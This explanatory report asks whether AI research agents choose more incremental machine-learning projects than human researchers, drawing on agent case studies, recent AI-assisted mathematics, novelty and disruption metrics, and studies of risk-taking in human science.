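# Whether AI research agents are more incremental than human machine learning researchers

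## AI research agents and the question about them

An AI research agent is a language model that works with tools and a control program to carry out several stages of research with little or no human help. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and code. The tools usually include a search engine for academic papers, a web browser and a computer for running code. The control program gives the model its instructions, returns the result of each step and starts the next. Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data, suits these agents well because its experiments typically run entirely on a computer, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

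Language-model systems have written complete papers since 2024, and many observers have complained that these systems choose small, safe projects. One recent paper is titled *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026). Others have noticed the same tendency but were less troubled by it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a scope, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced more notes, drafts and proofs in optimisation theory and physical science than the two researchers could check. They thought much of it resembled the incremental work that most scientists do most of the time.

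That impression comes from a partial reading and no measured comparison with people, but it raises this report's two questions. The first is whether AI research agents are more incremental than comparable people, meaning that their projects depart less from earlier work. The second is whether being more incremental is a fault, which a yes to the first would not settle. Gusev and Bernal Neira hold that most scientific progress comes from incremental work and that research institutions have grown up around it. Yamada and colleagues, who built one of the best-known agents, are less comfortable and list naive or underdeveloped ideas among its common failures. They also doubt how far such systems can make great conceptual leaps. How much this matters for machine learning depends partly on how much work at the frontier of AI requires open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-specified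 scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they do not know, and nobody else has established it.

### The stages of a project

Yamada and colleagues built the AI Scientist, a joint effort of the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. A person first names a subfield of machine learning, and the language model then builds up an archive of possible directions. A direction is the question a project pursues and the general approach it takes. Each entry has a title, a reason the idea deserves attention and a plan for experiments. Next the agent searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any idea too close to existing work. This search catches duplicates, but an idea that differs only slightly from a known paper can still pass.

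The agent runs its experiments in one of two ways. In the first, people supply code that reproduces the training of a popular algorithm, and the agent works through its plan in order. In the second, the agent writes its own starting code and then runs a tree search. It tries several versions of the program, keeps the one that performs best and creates new versions from it. The agent first gets a working version, then tunes its settings, runs the planned experiments, and finally runs ablations, in which it removes one component at a time to learn what each contributes. After every experiment, the model writes notes in the style of a lab journal.

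The agent uses those notes and its plots to fill in a blank conference template, section by section. It searches the literature again for up to 20 rounds to find citations, and writes a justification for each. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then produces five reviews of the manuscript and a summary verdict to accept or reject it.

Not every system covers this whole route, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes several that start and stop at different points. ResearchAgent defines a problem, proposes a method and designs an experiment, but runs no code and writes no paper. Agent Laboratory goes from a literature review through experiments to a report, and people can step in along the way. FARS, from the company Analemma, ran without human help and produced more than 100 papers at a reported cost of $104,000. A ResearchAgent proposal shows the system's initial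 idea, but not whether it would have survived an experiment. The idea in a finished FARS paper has survived one, and may have changed in the process.

### Where the direction gets chosen

A 2026 project by Kirgis and colleagues illustrates the separate choices. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for processors to run experiments.

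The area was tabular foundation models, which are general-purpose models that make predictions from data in rows and columns. The question was how to detect distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it bases its predictions on, so that the predictions may no longer be reliable. The human researchers chose both the area and the question, and they wrote out the question without hinting at promising approaches.

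From there the agent worked alone. It chose the methods, considering six distinct approaches to building a detector. The researchers later found its opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas. The agent also chose the experiments, mostly adding artificial shifts to real tables and using data with naturally occurring shifts only at the end. It then had to decide whether to continue or stop. Within fourteen hours it had rejected all six approaches, and it spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work.

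Kirgis and colleagues point out that their set-up may have pushed the agent that way, since it had to deliver a paper. Even so, the case shows that an agent can begin with an ambitious question, propose sensible methods, and end with a much more modest paper because of choices it makes along the way. Someone who read only the finished paper would not know which choices had made it modest, or who had made them.

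The division of labour between people and agents also varies between studies. In the AI Scientist's best-known test, the people running it supplied only the broad theme of a workshop, and the agent came up with the question. But they also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, so the manuscripts that others saw also reflected human taste. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agent even more freedom, in some runs leaving it a whole field to choose from. A study that gives the agent its question can provide some evidence about the agent's methods and persistence, but not about which question it would have chosen.

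### Choosing a problem and solving one

The mathematics of autumn 2026 makes it difficult to accept, without further evidence, that agents' projects are modest because agents cannot manage anything harder.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, important questions that had resisted solution for many years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians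 confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

People had recognized without help from AI that the problem was worth solving. Alpöge had been drawn to it since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He also steered much of the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

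OpenAI's release of 6 October involved far less steering. The company published 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of those problems as solved in full and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. People again supplied the problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), but did not explain in its announcement how it had chosen them.

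So the model obtained a result on roughly one problem in eleven. For OpenAI that was a success, because the company could afford more than 3,600 failed attempts. An agent with one project, a fixed budget and a paper to deliver would, at the same odds, have good reason to avoid famous problems and look for a tractable one, meaning one likely to yield a definite result within the time, money and skill available. The same system could therefore look bold or timid depending on who pays for the failed attempts.

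An earlier case, from August 2026, falls between the two activities. An Anthropic employee with no training in mathematics asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and let the model decide how. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty further agents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros in question lie where Riemann said all of them lie, up from the best earlier figure of about 42%. Anthropic describes this as an unintended byproduct of the original request. A person had set the target, and the model reached a lesser result that was still a large advance on what people had proved.

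None of this shows that agents choose well. People already agree that a famous problem is important, and in mathematics it also has a clear test of success. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, says that finding concrete constructions for well-defined questions is an important part of research mathematics, but only a part. The rest includes what researchers call taste, the judgement about which problems, methods and experiments are worth pursuing.

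The mathematical results may also not carry over to machine learning. An agent can use a proof checker to test whether an argument holds, but no such program exists for checking whether an experiment was informative or a finding matters. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering their projects required but misjudged how much evidence they needed. They also ran on different models from those that produced the mathematical results. Still, the proofs mean we cannot conclude that a larger project was beyond an agent just because it picked a small one. The agent may have judged the options poorly, or it may have responded sensibly to instructions and budgets that favour a sure result.

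### How machine learning researchers publish

Human researchers leave a record of their choices mainly in their papers, and machine learning papers vary widely. Many first appear as preprints, which researchers post on a public server before peer review or without it. A preprint may be a landmark or a student's abandoned project, and readers can't tell which from the fact that it is online.

Computer scientists rely more on conferences than on journals for formal publication. Researchers submit a paper to the main programme of a conference such as NeurIPS or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and several other researchers review it. NeurIPS reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall rating. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions to its main programme in 2025. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, and the organisers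 select a small share, called orals, for talks. Orals are therefore heavily filtered and far from what a typical researcher produces in a year.

Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the main conference, each with its own theme and a lower standard for acceptance. A manuscript by the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collected instructive failures in deep learning and accepted 70% of its submissions. A workshop paper may present early results from a large project or all the results of a small one.

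These ranks are a rough guide to quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The ranks are an even rougher guide to ambition, because originality is one score among several, and a careful paper that slightly improves a known method can do well on the others.

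Graduate students write a large part of this literature, alongside academics and company lab staff. Typically a doctoral student runs the experiments and is listed as first author, and a supervisor is listed last. The supervisor has often suggested the area and sometimes the question, much as the NeurIPS authors gave their question to an agent. A student's first paper may therefore reflect the supervisor's choice of direction as much as the student's.

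## What "incremental" means and how it is measured

A reviewer who calls a machine learning paper incremental may mean that it addresses an old question, combines well-known components, or raises a test score by only half a point. A paper can have any one of these faults without the others. Researchers who study AI research agents usually measure one or two of them, so we learn little from a finding that agents are "more incremental" than people unless we know which faults were measured.

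| Sense | A project is incremental when | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | it brings a new method to an old question | Labels for whether the question and method appear in earlier papers |
| Combination | it joins parts that already exist | Labels for the kind of contribution; pairs of cited journals |
| Distance | it stays close to the papers it started from | Exploration distance |
| Range | it belongs to a set of ideas that resemble one another | Exploration breadth; entropy |
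| Effect | it improves a measured result only slightly | Difference in test scores |
| Importance | experts think little depends on it | Ratings, prizes, citations |

Unlike the others, range describes a set of ideas rather than a single idea. If a hundred agents all propose the same radical project, each idea is far from its starting papers, but the set is as narrow as possible.

### Small edits and elaborate combinations

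The residual connection was incremental in two of these senses, its question and its distance from earlier work, but its effect and importance were enormous. A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, and by 2015 researchers knew that adding more layers eventually made a network worse, even on the data it had trained on. The question was old, and other researchers had already tried similar shortcuts with adjustable gates. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft added the input of each small group of layers back to its output, so a group that computes F(x) passes on F(x) + x. With this one addition they trained a network of 152 layers, and nearly all of today's large language models use residual connections.

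One of the ideas in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* is an example of the opposite case. The ResearchAgent system received five papers about learning from graphs, which are networks of linked items. It proposed PolyWalk-LR, a method with four components: local message passing, random-walk embeddings, polynomial attention and a matrix of relations between labels. At least three of the four match the subjects of the starting papers. Nobody ran the experiment, so the effect is unknown. It may well be nothing, since another of the five papers is titled *Classic GNNs Are Strong Baselines*, which means that older and simpler graph networks are already hard to beat.

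*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) found that published papers by people more often replace or separate one component of an existing method, while language models more often integrate several methods. If "incremental" means modifying one thing, then people are more incremental than language models, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about agents.

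### Choosing a project because it will work

Incrementalism is a property of a project, while tractability-seeking is a reason for choosing one. Someone who seeks tractability accepts a less important result in exchange for a better chance of getting one. The two often occur together because small steps from known work tend to succeed, but either can occur alone. A researcher may choose the most important problem in the field without considering the odds of success, and after two years have only a half-point gain on a benchmark. An agent may propose a small variation because it came up with nothing else, without trading importance for a better chance of success.

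A finished project is therefore weak evidence of why it was chosen. To show that an agent favors tractable projects, an experimenter would need to know which options the agent had, how likely each was to work and how much each mattered. The experimenter would then need to see the agent choose a safer option over a more important one.

Instructions can also push an agent towards modest projects. In the prompts that *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* reprints, Agent Laboratory's model is told to find an idea unlike anything seen before, but also to "aim for a very simple experiment". The AI Scientist is told to propose high-impact ideas, but only ones an academic laboratory could afford.

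### Distance and breadth between texts

Measures of distance and range mostly rely on text embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both studies above use Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which produces up to 2,560 numbers for each text. Each list defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, and cosine distance is one minus that. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 0.5 for arrows 60 degrees apart, and 1 for arrows at right angles.

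Exploration distance compares an idea with the papers the agent started from. Write **e** for an embedding scaled to length one, and S for the set of starting papers. The centroid **c** is the average direction of those papers:

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{\sum_{p \in S} \mathbf{e}_p}{\left\lVert \sum_{p \in S} \mathbf{e}_p \right\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{Distance}(x) = 1 - \mathbf{e}_x \cdot \mathbf{c}$$

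The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. For arrows of length one, that sum is the cosine of the angle between them.

Because the formula measures distance from the centroid, the average of the starting papers, an idea that blends them all equally gets the lowest possible score, even if nobody had thought of combining them. For example, if the arrows of two starting papers are at right angles, each lies 45 degrees from the centroid, at a distance of about 0.29. An equal blend of the two lies on the centroid, at a distance of 0.

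Exploration breadth is the average distance between all pairs in a set of n ideas:

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \mathbf{e}_{x_i} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{x_j}\right)$$

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, the set contains the ideas that agents generated in one research area from many different groups of five papers. Part of the set's breadth therefore comes from the variety of the starting papers, which the researchers sampled. An agent could stay close to its starting papers every time and still produce a broad set.

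*The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns that embedding distances can reflect style as well as content, and a machine's proposal reads very differently from a published abstract. To address this, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* used a language model to extract the research question and technical method from every text, human or machine, and embedded only those extracts. This removes most differences in format, though the extracts may carry habits of the model that wrote them.

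A more basic problem is that an irrelevant idea scores very well. A proposal about baking bread would be very far from five papers on graph learning. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) even includes something similar in its requirements for any sound measure. It says a paper should score as more novel against the literature of an unrelated field than against that of its own. This requirement makes sense because a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. But it means that a large distance can be a sign that an idea is original or just that it is off topic, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

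Liu and Zhai also tested whether novelty scores fall when the earlier literature already contains a paper's claims. Two embedding-based measures detected exact copies and paraphrases almost every time. Liu and Zhai then paraphrased a quarter of each paper's claims and inserted each one into a different earlier paper. The novelty score fell for 66% of the papers tested with one measure and for only 53% with the other. Such measures can therefore rate an idea as new when its parts are all known but come from many sources.

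Comparisons between fields also need care. Texts cluster more tightly in some domains than in others, as *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) points out, and scores based on closeness become much less accurate when a collection mixes domains. A distance of 0.4 may therefore be large in one field and ordinary in another.

### Sorting ideas into kinds

Researchers can also label each idea and count the labels instead of measuring distances. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* labels whether each idea's research question appears in the five starting papers, and whether its method does. To check the labels, the researchers had three language models answer independently. All three agreed on 74.0% of the question labels and 77.6% of the method labels. The models were fairly consistent with each other, but no person checked whether their answers were right. Also,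 a question missing from the five starting papers may already be familiar from other papers.

Chen and colleagues use a finer scheme, which they call a taxonomy of research taste. They use "taste" more narrowly than usual, to mean the kinds of problem and contribution that a source tends to produce. Each idea gets two labels. The first is the reason the idea seems worth doing, chosen from seven options: a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure and a shortage of resources. The second is the kind of contribution the idea makes, also chosen from seven options, such as synthesis, formal derivation or building a system.

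With such labels one can compare two sources, say people and a model, by their shares in each category. Total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum. With P(c) and Q(c) for the shares of the two sources in category c:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c} \left| P(c) - Q(c) \right|$$

The result is the share of one source's ideas that would have to change category for the two to match. Chen and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each source with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

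$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_c Q(c) \log_2 \frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

It also runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sources with no category in common, but has no such simple reading.

Normalized entropy describes one source at a time and measures how evenly it spreads its ideas over k categories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k} \sum_{c} P(c) \log_2 P(c)$$

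A source with all its ideas in one category has a normalized entropy of 0, and a perfectly even one has a normalized entropy of 1. Suppose a source puts 60% of its ideas in one of seven categories and spreads the rest evenly, about 6.7% in each of the other six. The large category contributes 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6), or 0.44, and the six small ones together contribute 0.4 × log₂(1/0.067), or 1.56. Dividing the sum, 2.00, by log₂ 7, which is 2.81, gives a normalized entropy of about 0.71. A value of 0.7 or even 0.8 therefore does not mean that a source is nearly even.

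This source has a total variation distance of 0.46 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.17 from a perfectly even one. A second source could also have 60% of its ideas in one category, but a different one. Both would have an entropy of 0.71, because entropy measures how evenly ideas are spread across categories, regardless of which category is largest. Yet 53% of the ideas would have to move to turn one source into the other.

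All of these numbers depend on the labels. There are only seven categories, so two ideas labeled "synthesis" may have nothing else in common. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to assign the labels and report high agreement with two of the paper's authors, with Cohen's kappa at 0.84 and 0.81 for the two labels. (Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) However, they tested the model on the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories, and these two could see the model's label when they judged it, both of which tend to raise agreement.

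The same scheme includes a score from 0 to 3 for "surface stitching", meaning a superficial combination of earlier work. A separate score is useful because a synthesis can be a real contribution. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested produced many syntheses and almost no stitching.

### What citations reveal

Long before language models wrote proposals, researchers who study science itself looked for originality in citations. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined which journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals they counted how often papers in a given year cited both. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number and dates of each paper's citations the same, to see how often the pair would turn up by chance. *Novelpy* (2022), which describes a software package for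 such measures, gives the score as

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation across the shuffled versions. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one.

Each paper has a list of scores. Uzzi et al. used the median to measure a paper's conventionality and the 10th percentile, near the unusual end, to measure its novelty. Among papers that were highly conventional overall but had some unusual pairs, 9.11% became hits, meaning they reached the top 5% by citations. The figure was 5.33% for papers with unusual pairs but low conventionality, and 2.05% for papers with neither unusual pairs nor high conventionality. This suggests that good combinations are mostly familiar, so a combination made largely of known parts isn't necessarily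 weak.

The measure suits machine learning poorly because it is based on journals, while much of the field's work appears at a few large conferences. A paper that connected two ideas for the first time would look entirely conventional if both came from NeurIPS. Schopf and Färber (2026) add in *Is this Idea Novel?* that counting which references occur together cannot detect the same idea expressed in different words.

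The disruption index looks at what happens afterwards. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, devised it for patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, extended it to scientific papers and software. (*Nature* published their study in 2019.) If a paper displaces the work it built on, later researchers will cite it alone. If it develops that work, they will cite both. Let N_F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only the references:

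$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

The index runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption. In one of Funk and Owen-Smith's examples, three later patents cite only the new invention, two cite both it and its predecessors, and one cites only a predecessor. The index is (3 − 2)/6, or 0.17.

This index measures the direction of a contribution but not its size, and Funk and Owen-Smith stress that inventions people call incremental can bring substantial improvements. Important scientific papers can also score as developmental. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) reports that 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers scored below zero, on the developmental side of the index. One of them reported Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter near absolute zero, in sodium atoms. It extended another group's recent discovery of the same state in rubidium,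 and it scored −0.55.

Researchers also dispute whether the index measures what it should. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that the index falls mechanically as reference lists grow, because later papers that cite a paper with a longer list have more chances to cite one of its references as well. In the paper's data, the average score turns negative at about 11 references, and the same pattern appears in randomised citation networks that contain no real disruption. Huang and Xie propose scoring a paper against one reference at a time and averaging the results.

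Lin and colleagues reply that the index shows no consistent trend with the length of reference lists when team size is held constant. They add that the proposed replacement turns the scores of 106 of the 107 developmental Nobel papers positive, including the one on sodium. That is a real weakness in the replacement, but the reply does not account for the results from the randomised networks. Anyone using the original index to compare agents' papers with people's would be wise to match the papers by length of reference list first.

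That comparison is hardly possible yet. The index requires years of later citations, which a paper from 2025 does not have and an unpublished proposal may never get. Wu and colleagues also found that computing was one of the few exceptions to their pattern, and their database covered only journal articles.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* makes up for the lack of citations by averaging how well the 20 most similar earlier human papers were cited. In a test on 16,500 human papers, the rank correlation between a paper's own citations and those of its similar papers was only 0.155. That is too weak to judge a single idea, though the measure may show a difference between averages over thousands of ideas.

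### Asking experts

Experts can in principle judge qualities that none of these formulas measure, including whether a question matters. In 2022 and 2023, the ICLR conference asked reviewers to rate the novelty and significance of each submission's technical and empirical contributions separately. Schopf and Färber collected 6,410 submissions and dropped every one whose ratings differed by more than one point, either between reviewers or between the technical and empirical scores. This removed 45% of the papers, leaving 3,535. Some of the dropped papers may simply have been stronger on one side than the other, but the size of the loss shows that such ratings often diverge.

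Experts can disagree about whether an idea is novel even when they compare it with the most relevant papers. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) examines eight such disagreements between two experts. In four, one expert had overlooked details in a paper, and in two, they took different views of a subtle contribution.

Ratings can also merge senses of "incremental" that need to be kept separate. ICLR's form combined novelty and significance in a single score. Schopf and Färber built a five-point scale from those scores, and its middle point covers new combinations of known approaches, applications to new contexts and incremental updates, so two papers rated 3 may be incremental in different ways.

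Reviewers also don't separate novelty from general quality. Liu and Zhai took ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed on the highest or lowest novelty ratings. A paper's group, high or low, correctly predicted whether it was accepted in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. Reviewers may have rejected papers because they offered nothing new. But one automatic system, RAG-Novelty, matched the reviewers' ratings well, and did so equally well when Liu and Zhai replaced its summary of related work with one for a different paper. It could therefore reproduce the ratings from the title and abstract, without the earlier work needed to judge whether anything was new.

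## How incremental human machine learning research is

Most measurements of how cautiously human researchers choose problems come from biomedicine. Databases in that field list the chemicals each paper discusses, so sociologists can check whether a paper combines chemicals that nobody had combined before. We have to rely on these results for machine learning too, though they may not apply there. There is unusually good evidence about how machine learning conferences judge papers, and those judgments affect what a researcher gains by taking a risk.

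### Repeated and new combinations

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network from 6.5 million abstracts in MEDLINE, a large collection of medical literature. Each point is a chemical, and a link joins two chemicals that appear in the same article. They classified the links in each year's articles by comparing them with earlier articles. A repeat link joins chemicals that were already linked. A new link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a jump involves a chemical that had never appeared.

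From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed over the period, even though the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Many of the untried links would have been pointless to study, but Foster and colleagues infer that scientists' preference for known links grew stronger.

The 85.8% is a share of links, not papers. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 pairs, and just one of them may make it original. The figure therefore overstates how many biomedical papers contain no new combinations.

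Riskier papers earned more citations on average. Articles with only repeat links received 8.38, those with at least one new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Their citations also varied more, so a risky paper was harder to predict even after it was published. To decide whether the risk was worth taking, Foster and colleagues multiplied the average citations by the probability p that a project ends in a publication at all. A new combination breaks even with a repeat when

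$$p_{\text{new}} \times 11.00 = p_{\text{repeat}} \times 8.38, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{\text{new}} = 0.76 \, p_{\text{repeat}}$$

If repeat projects succeed 80% of the time, for example, projects with a new combination must succeed at least 61% of the time to be worth trying for the citations alone. Projects with a new chemical must succeed at least 0.65 times as often as repeat projects. Foster and colleagues think such projects actually succeed less often than this, which would make caution the better strategy for an ordinary career. But they could not observe the odds, because failed projects leave no article, so their conclusion depends on a plausible guess about how often projects fail.

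Some scientists take the risk anyway. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take such risks for the chance of exceptional recognition. Prizewinners may also have had the money and job security to survive a few failures.

Counts of published papers also leave out failed projects. If safe projects succeed more often than risky ones, they will make up a larger share of published papers than of the projects scientists attempt. The counts therefore cannot show how strongly scientists prefer safe projects.

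### Which ideas scientists say they would pursue

A large survey by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, comes closer to measuring scientists' preferences. Bao and colleagues invited researchers who had written 121,640 preprints to judge ideas related to their own work, and 6,749 took part. Language models were given the puzzle each preprint addressed and its factual background, but not the preprint's hypotheses, and proposed their own. Each researcher then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

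When Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses rated by the same scientist, probability had the most weight in predicting willingness to pursue an idea, at 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. Bao and colleagues read this as a sign that scientists avoid risk.

That reading seems right, with some limits. Novelty still counted in an idea's favour when the other ratings were equal. Nobody rated importance, so the survey cannot establish that scientists were seeking tractability. A false hypothesis can also lead to a definite result. But scientists seldom predict no effect. Only 0.8% of the preprints contained such a hypothesis, and every model proposed them even less often.

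The survey covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not machine learning. Bao and colleagues left out the main preprint server for computing and mathematics because models might have memorised its papers during training, and because papers in those fields rarely set out to test a hypothesis.

Among the fields Bao and colleagues covered, the preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine and weakest in social science. They suspect that life scientists are careful because failed experiments are expensive. By the same reasoning, machine learning researchers might be bolder when an experiment takes an hour on one processor, and as careful as biologists when a single training run would use up the year's budget.

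The survey also found that hypotheses from models that reason at length before answering were about as diverse as the authors' own, while those from other models were more alike. People had supplied the puzzle, so this comparison measures the range of answers to a given question and doesn't show who would choose a bolder question.

### When caution slows a whole field

A choice that suits one scientist's career may be bad for the field. In 2015, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tested this with a similar network of molecules in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They drew on more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*. They measured efficiency by the number of experiments it took to uncover a given share of the links known today, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when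 choosing topics for investigation*. They then used a supercomputer to try thousands of other strategies on the same network.

The scientists had concentrated on well-studied, central molecules, and did so more as their fields matured. The efficient strategies instead became riskier over time and connected increasingly distant molecules, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Staying close to known molecules worked well in a young field, where many nearby experiments succeeded, but became inefficient once most of the easy links had been found.

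The efficiency of incremental work therefore depends partly on the age of the field, and parts of machine learning are only a few years old. The measure also counts all links equally, so a strategy that quickly uncovers thousands of minor links would score higher than one that finds a few important ones.

Other evidence does take importance into account. In an analysis described in Nautilus, Lixia Yao and colleagues compared US biomedical resource allocation with the country's health needs. Earlier allocations and research influenced the distribution far more than current needs did. People's choices of what to study can drift from what matters most even when the aim, better health, is fairly clear.

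### Disruption and the size of a field

Another measure of how incremental human research tends to be is whether papers displace earlier work or develop it. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. They applied the disruption index to almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The index is high when later papers cite a new work without also citing its predecessors.

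*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the measured decline in disruptiveness to records with missing references. If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets the highest possible disruptiveness score as soon as anyone cites it. Such records became rarer over the years, which pulled the average down. The problem was hard to see because a fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of the charts. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for a random sample of these papers and found that 93% did contain references. When they removed the records with the highest possible score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

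Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline still appears in their critics' own statistical model. They also said that the critics' data contained three times as many papers without references as their own, and that nearly 100 other studies had found a decline, some by analysing text instead of citations. In 2026 *Nature* published the critique under a milder title, according to VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Holst works. The critique now says that the faulty records "can partially drive" the decline. The two sides still disagree about how much of the decline is real.

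How incremental human research is now matters more for a comparison with agents than how it has changed. Even if papers in 1960 were more disruptive, an agent working in 2026 competes with the people publishing now. The size of their field may be a better guide to how incremental their work is. Chu and Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that when too many papers appear at once, readers and reviewers cannot consider each new idea on its merits. They understand a paper by relating it to famous earlier ones, and authors learn to tie their work to those.

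Chu and Evans tested the idea on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They estimate that when a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, 49% of them score on the disruptive side of the index. The share drops to 27% at 10,000 papers and 13% at 100,000. The top papers also become harder to displace. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 at 1,000 papers to 0.74 at 100,000.

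Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in their data, and its conferences have grown fast. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021. If the pattern holds in machine learning, most human papers in the field develop existing ideas. But the percentages come from a fit across all subjects, and Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, although field size still mattered after they accounted for time. Some of the difference between small and large fields could also come from citation habits, such as the length of reference lists.

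### What conference reviewers reward

Reviewers at machine learning conferences are supposed to value originality. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reprints the reviewer instructions from NeurIPS 2014. Reviewers had to consider whether the problem or the approach was new, but a new combination of familiar techniques also counted as original. They also had to consider whether the paper was a complete piece of work with well-supported claims, and whether it handled a difficult problem better than earlier research.

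The 2014 form also had an impact score with only two options. Reviewers could mark a paper as different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, or as "incremental and unlikely to have much impact", even if it was technically correct and well executed. NeurIPS thus treated incremental work as a shortcoming, but based acceptance mainly on a separate quality score. The 2021 form had no impact score. Reviewers discussed originality in the same text box as quality, clarity and significance, and then gave one overall rating.

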